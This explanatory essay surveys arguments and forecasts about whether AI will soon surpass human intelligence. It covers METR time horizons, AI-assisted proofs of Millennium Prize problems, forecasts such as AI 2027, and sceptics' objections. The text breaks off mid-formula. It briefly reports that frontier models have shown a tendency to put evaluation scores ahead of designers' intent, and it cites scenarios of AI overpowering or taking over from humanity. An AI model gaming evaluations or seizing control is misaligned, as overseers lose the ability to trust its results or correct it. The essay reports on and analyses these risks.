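# Is AI about to surpass human intelligence? The arguments today and how opinion has changed since 2000

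## What surpassing human intelligence would mean, and where AI systems stand

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work for which people use their intelligence, such as proving theorems, writing software or answering questions. For most of the field's history, each system did only one such job. The systems of late 2026 do many, and some who build and study them expect machines to overtake people at nearly all intellectual work within a few years. Others think present methods will never get that far, or will get there slowly. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about how to define surpassing human intelligence.

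Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of researchers, is stricter. It requires unaided machines to do every task, including physical labour, better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field. Some writers, including at Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, describe it as AI that also improves itself. Self-improvement is better treated separately, because how a system came about is a different question from what it can do.

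A forecast can depend heavily on which term it uses. Suppose that a system can do whatever an accountant, a lawyer or a programmer does at a screen, as well as an ordinary member of the profession, but costs twice as much to run as the professional earns and cannot mend a roof. It would count as AGI but not as HLMI, because it is too expensive and cannot do physical work such as roofing, and nobody would call it superintelligent. A forecaster who expects this system in 2029, and cheap machines that can also mend roofs in 2050, would give answers 21 years apart to what sounds like the same question, depending on the term used. In surveys, AI researchers' answers also change with the wording of the question.

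Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. If the process is strong enough that progress keeps accelerating, the result is an intelligence explosion. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour fails half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes for them. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that the horizon on certain software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, compared with 8 for doubling every four months.

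### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that AI is about to surpass us often mean three things at once: that AI will soon exceed people at most intellectual work, that the change will be fast, and that it will be dangerous. "Soon" refers to when AI will pass us, while "fast" refers to how quickly it will go from human level to far beyond it and how quickly the rest of the world will change in response.

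Williams draws a similar distinction. He describes three related views common among people who work on AI safety: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then transform the world in very little time. Each, he notes, combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about speed and scale. Williams is a sceptic, but he thinks the best sceptical arguments apply only to the claims about speed and scale, not to the claim that AI is heading towards systems of this kind.

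The claim that AI will be dangerous goes further than the claim that it will surpass human intelligence. In a survey of November's warnings, Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. She said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and that the systems produced by such a feedback loop could very easily overpower human civilisation in a conflict. These claims about pace and power don't establish whether such systems would start a conflict, which depends on what they aim at and how well people can control them.

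A person can also fear AI without expecting it to surpass human intelligence, or expect it to do so without much fear. Common Dreams reports that the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein thinks no superintelligence is coming and that the danger lies in the people who own the technology. It also reports that AI's proponents expect superintelligence to help cure diseases and end scarcity. Test results bear on the first claim, measurements of the speed of AI research bear on the second, and the third needs evidence about how systems behave when their instructions and incentives conflict.

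### How developers make present systems

Much of the later argument depends on how these systems acquire their abilities. Current models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers begin by pretraining the network on text. They cut the text into short pieces, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the piece that actually comes next. If *p* was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of pieces.

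The network learns whatever regularities help it predict text, including a good deal of grammar and algebra that nobody programmed into it. Developers found that predictions keep improving as they add computing power, data and parameters to the same basic method, a practice known as scaling.

A pretrained model continues text, and a plausible continuation of a hard exam question may well be a wrong answer. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of helpful replies and on human ratings, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and the program checks, for example, whether software passes its tests or a number matches the known answer. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If 3 attempts in 100 succeed at the start, the model learns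 from those 3, and more succeed in the next round. No human has to know how to solve the problem, so human skill sets no obvious limit on how good the model can become.

The method needs an easy and reliable way to check results. Mathematics and programming have one, but a hiring decision or a plan for a new business does not, because the outcome is known only later and competent people disagree about it even then. Developers can use human judges or another model instead, but these make mistakes, and training rewards whatever they approve, good or bad. Even an exact check can reward the wrong thing. Mother Jones notes that frontier models have shown a tendency to prioritize scoring well on evaluations over what their designers wanted.

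Finally, developers connect the trained model to tools such as a web browser and a command line and let it work towards a goal over many steps. They call the result an agent and can run thousands of copies at once.

### What the systems did in mathematics in 2026

AI has advanced furthest in subjects where answers can be checked, and mathematics is the clearest example. Two of the 2026 results concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them before 2026.

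The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure (unrelated to the probability above), *ν* its viscosity, and *f* any external force on it. Viscosity tends to smooth a flow out. The prize problem is to determine whether it always keeps a three-dimensional flow smooth, or whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the velocity becomes infinite in a finite time.

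On 8 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the solution as a vortex that spirals in towards a point and speeds up as it shrinks, while very large terms in the equations cancel exactly. The solution uses a smooth outside force, which the official wording of the problem allows. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents found it under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the solution came 88 hours after the first agents were launched. Writing it in Lean, a programming language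 that lets a computer verify every step of a proof, and checking it took another 17 hours.

The 88-hour figure may slightly overstate the machines' ability, because knowing that a problem has just been solved helps whoever tries it next. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year with the help of AI models, and had made a breakthrough in mid-August. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt after the company had heard of their progress. OpenAI wrote that rumours of solved prize problems had inspired its effort.

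In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper published with it, as Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster went further and claimed a singularity with no outside force. That result was less secure when they posted it, because it depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

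On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many consider the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … for suitable *s*, and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they can be.

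*Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, in Hindustan Times, describes how Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's model, divided the work of finding the proof. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that has no counterpart for whole numbers, so Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and he admits he is not yet expert in the parts it supplied. He published 17 million lines of Lean but no readable proof, because the machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages.

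Reports from the days that followed contradict one another on whether anyone had verified this. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), posted on the evening of 20 November, compared the theorem in the code with the real Riemann hypothesis. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled, the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. Two later reports missed this. Hindustan Times, in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, wrote that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the theorem was the real Riemann hypothesis, and Common Dreams was still calling the claim unverified the week after the announcement.

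A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had vetted its wording of the hypothesis long before. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two separate tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's wording. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that have been mathematically proven never to accept an invalid one. Sutherland used an Anthropic tool to run his checks, but the checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can run.

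On 4 December, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the formally verified proof as a moment of enormous historic significance, but said that the "rigorous human understanding" required for the prize was still to come and announced no award. Its president, Martin Bridson, has said that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The same article cites the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compares the proof to flying a helicopter up Everest and calling it mountaineering. Her comparison makes a fair point about what mathematics is for, but a weaker one about ability, since the AI did produce a verified proof.

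In mathematics, this puts AI very nearly above human level at finding proofs, with two reservations. First, a gifted mathematician chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. An earlier attempt by Claude, which Anthropic has described, produced a new result about the zeta function but left the hypothesis open. Second, there may also be a human proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement, and that mathematicians are still working through it.

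### Uneven ability

Results are also easy to check in computer security, because an attack on software either works or fails. Williams notes that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026. The systems remain weaker at judgment and open-ended work, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding. Researchers describe the systems' ability as uneven because it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that look no harder. This unevenness fits the way developers train the models, but whether the weak areas will catch up remains an open question.

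Observers interpret this record in three ways. Some believe superhuman AI is a few years away, because abilities are rising quickly and AI has begun to speed up AI research. Others believe current methods will not reach human-level intelligence, because the models lack something that more of the same training cannot supply. A third group, between these two, expects AI to keep advancing and to surpass people in many fields, but slowly enough for society to adapt.

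## The case that superhuman AI is a few years away

Most people who expect superhuman AI within a few years share one argument. The length of the tasks AI systems can complete is growing exponentially. AI research consists largely of such tasks, so AI systems will soon be able to do it. Progress then speeds up and soon leads to superintelligence, because a company can run thousands of AI researchers at once, and the improvements they find make them better researchers.

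In this argument, an AI that could do AI research could speed up progress even if it could not do other jobs, such as running a hotel. AI research suits present training methods fairly well because researchers spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and comparing scores, and a program can check most of that work. It is harder to check whether an experiment was worth running. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, on his blog thezvi, that much of the debate treats research taste, the skill of choosing experiments, as the main limit on automation.

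Experiments also need chips, and adding AI researchers does not add chips. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, calls this one of the biggest gaps in his picture of the future. He thinks nobody knows how research behaves when there is far more talent than computing power. In his view, the acceleration could fizzle out completely or "go vertical".

### From Good's argument to *AI 2027*

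I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes, described how machine intelligence could speed up its own improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

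Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected people to be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Neither he nor Good had any measurement of how close machines were to doing a researcher's work, so their argument was stronger about what would follow such a machine than about when it would arrive.

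The best-known recent version of this case is *AI 2027*, a dated scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *AI 2027* describes how AI agents might take over programming and then AI research during 2027, starting an intelligence explosion. It has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race on and the AI kills everyone. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed the scenario as a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article.

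The authors said their goal was predictive accuracy, but many readers took the title as a firmer prediction than it was. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ considerably. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance, and every other year less, may still see an even chance that the event comes after 2030. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. He acknowledged that every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

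### The growth of time horizons

Forecasters today do have a measurement, the time horizon, and METR's series is the one they use most. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering and research, or estimates how long they would need, and then has each model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve of this form to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

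Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a success rate of 80%, (*t*/*h*)^*β* must be 1/4, so if *β* were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the 80% horizons are indeed much shorter, although they have grown at a similar rate.

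The table gives the 50% horizons of some leading models. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the version of the series METR (2026) released in January. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
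|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
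| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | at the limit of the task suite |

The last rows are much less certain than the first. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the newest models fail very few. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours at least some of the time. People's times on the hardest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR considers values above 16 hours in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, unreliable.

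METR also corrected an error in March that lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. By November, it was describing the abilities that matter for AI research as harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

METR rounds the doubling time since 2019, 196 days, to seven months. The doubling time is 131 days if measured from 2023 and 89 days if measured from 2024. It also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier set of tasks, the doubling time from 2024 was 109 days, so changing the tasks alone shortened it by about a fifth. Lee concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the latest acceleration is real or a statistical artefact.

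The long-term trend is better supported. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human working times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the trend, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

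### From sixteen hours to a working year

Suppose that a model managed tasks of 16 hours in March 2026. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait until it reaches a working year is

*d* × log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7*d*

At seven months per doubling, the wait is about 49 months, until April 2030. At 3.6 months, the pace from 2024 on METR's earlier tasks, it is about 25 months, until April 2028. At the 89-day pace, the wait would end around November 2027.

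An error in the starting value changes the projected date less than an error in the pace. If the true horizon in March was 2.3 times longer or shorter than 16 hours, the date moves by 1.2 doublings, which is about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower. Mistaking one pace for the other moves the date by two years.

The calculation also assumes a constant pace, but progress could slow down or speed up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that progress since 2024 owes much to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning from a small base. Developers cannot keep multiplying its share of their computing power once that share is large, so the author expects slower progress from 2026 or 2027. Automated research, which the calculation leaves out, would speed progress up.

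METR measures the horizon on tasks that are scored automatically, rarely penalize mistakes and involve no other people or agents, so Witkin thinks the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives rough estimates for other kinds of work. The 50% horizon seems to be around 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check, and two to three times shorter than METR's on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the easy-to-check work is about 16 months ahead of METR's curve and the ordinary company work is four to six months behind it. If these estimates are right, allowing for METR's unrealistic tasks delays the projected date only modestly, at least for work inside AI companies.

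A year-long task may not be harder than a shorter one in the way the curve implies. Ajeya Cotra observes that people usually split a software project of many months into pieces of a few weeks or less and share them out. If every long project could be divided this way, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. But it could work for many projects, and then fewer than the seven doublings would be enough.

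A system with a horizon of 2,000 hours would succeed half the time at certain kinds of tasks that take a person a year of work, which still falls short of superintelligence. Getting from there to superintelligence depends on the acceleration that Good described.

### Who expects it, and when

In the most detailed recent forecast, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down considerably. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

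This was a large and sudden change. Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, and in August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate, published days earlier, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%.

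Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with research taste as the target, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028, though Lifland and colleagues suspect that such reports are too optimistic. In the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027. These dates are close together, but much of the input comes from a single company. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Lifland and colleagues also say that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to affect the main conclusions.

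Mowshowitz, who found the METR report unsurprising, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are treating that possibility as the baseline. But if nobody slows development, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* but is more cautious still. In June he gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, where AGI means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

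Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, has made perhaps the most alarming forecast. Speaking for himself in November, he said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. thezvi reports that he thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. Mother Jones describes such dates as outliers even among people who fear extreme risks from AI, most of whom think in terms of a few years. Cotra published a narrower forecast in March, guessing that by the end of 2026 agents would have a time horizon of over 100 hours on software tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it.

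By the time *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic was the most specific, forecasting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term for systems that are, among other things, smarter than a Nobel prizewinner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the forecast testable and judged it unlikely to come true. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a forecast. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the target in October 2025, he said the company might fail to meet it.

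### How earlier forecasts turned out

Much of Kokotajlo's reputation rests on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he posted in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. Alexander, who wrote this, was hardly neutral, since he was by then Kokotajlo's co-author. The scenario also got some things wrong. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than predicted, and AI reached a strong human level at the board game Diplomacy about three years early. AI propaganda proved less effective than Kokotajlo had feared. The scenario stopped before any intelligence explosion, so its success shows that he could foresee several years of ordinary progress, but not that he is right about what happens when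 AI automates research.

The early predictions in *AI 2027* held up well. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that events in mid-2025 were about one month behind the scenario, but conceded that these predictions were the easiest to verify. The forecasters later graded progress at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. Second Thoughts objected that this average depended mostly on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI does in the real world. The forecasters' own estimate of uplift, the boost that AI gives to people's work, was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue, which was at 80% of the predicted level in the grading, had since passed that level.

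The 17% figure matters more, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research. This kind of measure also changed most in November, when Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, that acceleration went from well behind the scenario to ahead of it within a year, though METR may have overestimated the effect, in which case the earlier grade may still be more accurate.

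Some earlier predictions of this kind have already failed. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good expected, and Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023, although his outer limit of 2030 has not passed. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025. Antena 3 reports that by January 2026 the group expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and that Kokotajlo acknowledged things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company developing it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's August update shortened its forecasts only slightly, before the large revision in November.

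Other forecasters followed the same pattern. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked named forecasters, including Amodei, Cotra and Lifland. Of those it followed through 2025, only one moved his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. FutureSearch notes that good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, but the article's author felt that he could predict his. Forecasts that shift together with each year's model releases are hardly independent, and another disappointing year would probably move many of them later.

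In 2026 Cotra erred in the other direction. On 14 January she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. By 5 March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she had called her forecast much too conservative. No measurement had yet passed her median, but the model METR tested that month reached at least 16 hours, above her 20th percentile with nine months of the year left. Redwood Research similarly underestimated the horizon on easily checked software tasks, expecting it to be about 4 times METR's rather than 20.

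### Forecasters with something to gain

AI company leaders profit when people believe that their products will soon outdo every expert. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, grants that these leaders want to promote their work and raise money, and that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to end up leading AI companies. It still gives their views some weight, because they see the next generation of systems first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. But they have also been too optimistic, and 80,000 Hours guesses that AI will take longer to advance than they expect, though perhaps only by a few years.

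People outside the companies say much the same, and commercial interest cannot explain their views. METR takes no money from AI developers. Lifland, a superforecaster (someone with a proven record in forecasting tournaments), works for a group that wants the industry to pause, which would cost the companies a lot of money. Redwood Research called Anthropic's date unlikely, but later came to expect faster progress after seeing what newer models could do.

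These people have closer ties to the companies, and to each other, than a list of their employers suggests. Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. One co-author of METR's report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the report, saying that competitors could use it. The independent forecasters have no product to sell, but they based their largest revision of 2026 on data that one of the companies supplied and outsiders cannot check.

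## The case that present methods will not reach human-level intelligence

These forecasts all extend a trend in what AI systems can do. If present methods leave out something that human intelligence requires, the trend could continue for years without reaching it. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and François Chollet each argue that large language models, the text-trained networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, lack something essential, though they disagree about what. Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that learning from data cannot produce a human-like mind in any realistic amount of time. All of them accept that machines could in principle match human intelligence. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was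 unlikely to produce AGI.

### LeCun's missing world model

In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). A world model predicts what state the world will be in after a given action, so a system that has one can plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions before taking any. LeCun also considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown, according to TVW.

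LeCun argues that human-level intelligence requires abilities that learning to predict text does not supply. The interview *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* lists them as a world model, planning, reasoning and persistent memory. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much harder to predict. His evidence, quoted by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), is that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere, or a robot that does a task without training for it.

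He supports the second premise with a calculation reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion pieces of text of about three bytes each, which comes to as much as roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes.

The comparison between visual data and text is weaker than it looks. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a terabyte of it may contain far less new information than a terabyte of text. People blind from birth also grow up with normal intelligence, and developers now add images and reinforcement learning to training on text.

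There is also direct evidence that language models can build world models, at least of small worlds. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* how Astra played games whose rules it had to discover. Astra wrote down the rules as it inferred them and used them to plan its moves. In a maze with moving guards, where it could also run code, it wrote one program to model the patrols and another to check its predictions against what happened. This meets LeCun's own definition of a world model, but the games have small boards and fixed rules, unlike real settings such as a busy road.

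LeCun has another argument, which he has made in lectures since 2023. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of *n* pieces is right is

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If each piece of an answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of being entirely right, and one of 5,000 pieces has less than a 1% chance. If nothing else affected the result, long tasks would almost always fail.

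But a model can notice and fix its errors. If it fixes a share *c* of them, the effective error rate falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *c*). Fixing 99% of them raises the chance of getting all 5,000 pieces right from under 1% to 95%, while fixing only half raises it to about 8%. The formula is therefore a good reason to doubt that models can do long work in which errors are hard to notice, but it predicts poorly when a program can check the work. With even one uncorrected error per million lines, the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had almost no chance of passing.

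LeCun grants that language models are good at code and mathematics, so his argument now mainly concerns the physical world. Even if he is right, AI could still surpass people at most work done at a screen. It would fall short of HLMI, which includes physical labour, but could still meet some definitions of AGI. A robot controlled by a language model would refute his argument if it learned to drive an unfamiliar vehicle in an afternoon.

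### Marcus on problems unlike the training data

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, bases his argument on a 1998 experiment in which he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. The network could copy even numbers it had never seen, but it failed on odd numbers. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so nothing in the training had taught the network to produce a final 1. A person would have seen the rule at once. Marcus concluded that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data and tend to fail outside it. He still held this view of language models when he wrote *A knockout blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM.

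Marcus wrote that article about experiments in which Apple researchers gave leading models classic puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so eight discs need 255. The models solved small versions and failed on larger ones, although the same simple rule solves them all. Marcus thought the result devastating, but he acknowledged that failure on a long puzzle can also come from a slip in carrying out a known rule, as it often does in people.

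In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Developers can reply that models don't need to generalize perfectly if their training covers enough kinds of problem, because a new task will then usually resemble one they have trained on. This would explain both the rapid progress and the odd failures, but Marcus's objection would still apply to work that changes in ways nobody anticipated.

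By November 2026 Marcus had a different complaint. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he told an interviewer that companies had stopped relying on larger networks alone and since late 2023 had surrounded them with ordinary programming, while letting the public believe otherwise. This surrounding program, which engineers call a harness, carries out the model's requests and controls what information the model receives. The harness of Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, which the company accidentally published in March, ran to more than 500,000 lines. Marcus considers such systems neurosymbolic, meaning they combine a neural network with explicit rules, and he had recommended such hybrids in 2022.

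He can fairly claim some credit, but the size of a harness does not show how much it contributes. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems, explains that the harness manages permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject, whereas the expert systems of the 1980s had specialists' knowledge written into their rules. Today that knowledge is in the network. If every leading company now builds hybrids, we can no longer infer the limits of their products from an argument against networks alone.

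Marcus thinks AGI is possible. At a summit in December 2025, he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for it (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). His argument would fail if a system built around a language model could do an ordinary job for months, handling situations unlike any in its training, without anyone writing rules for that job.

### Chollet and the ARC-AGI tests

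Chollet, a former Google engineer who co-founded ARC Prize, objects to the way researchers measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he pointed out that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data. High skill therefore says little about intelligence, which he defined as efficiency in learning new skills. Simplified, his measure is the average over many tasks of

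difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

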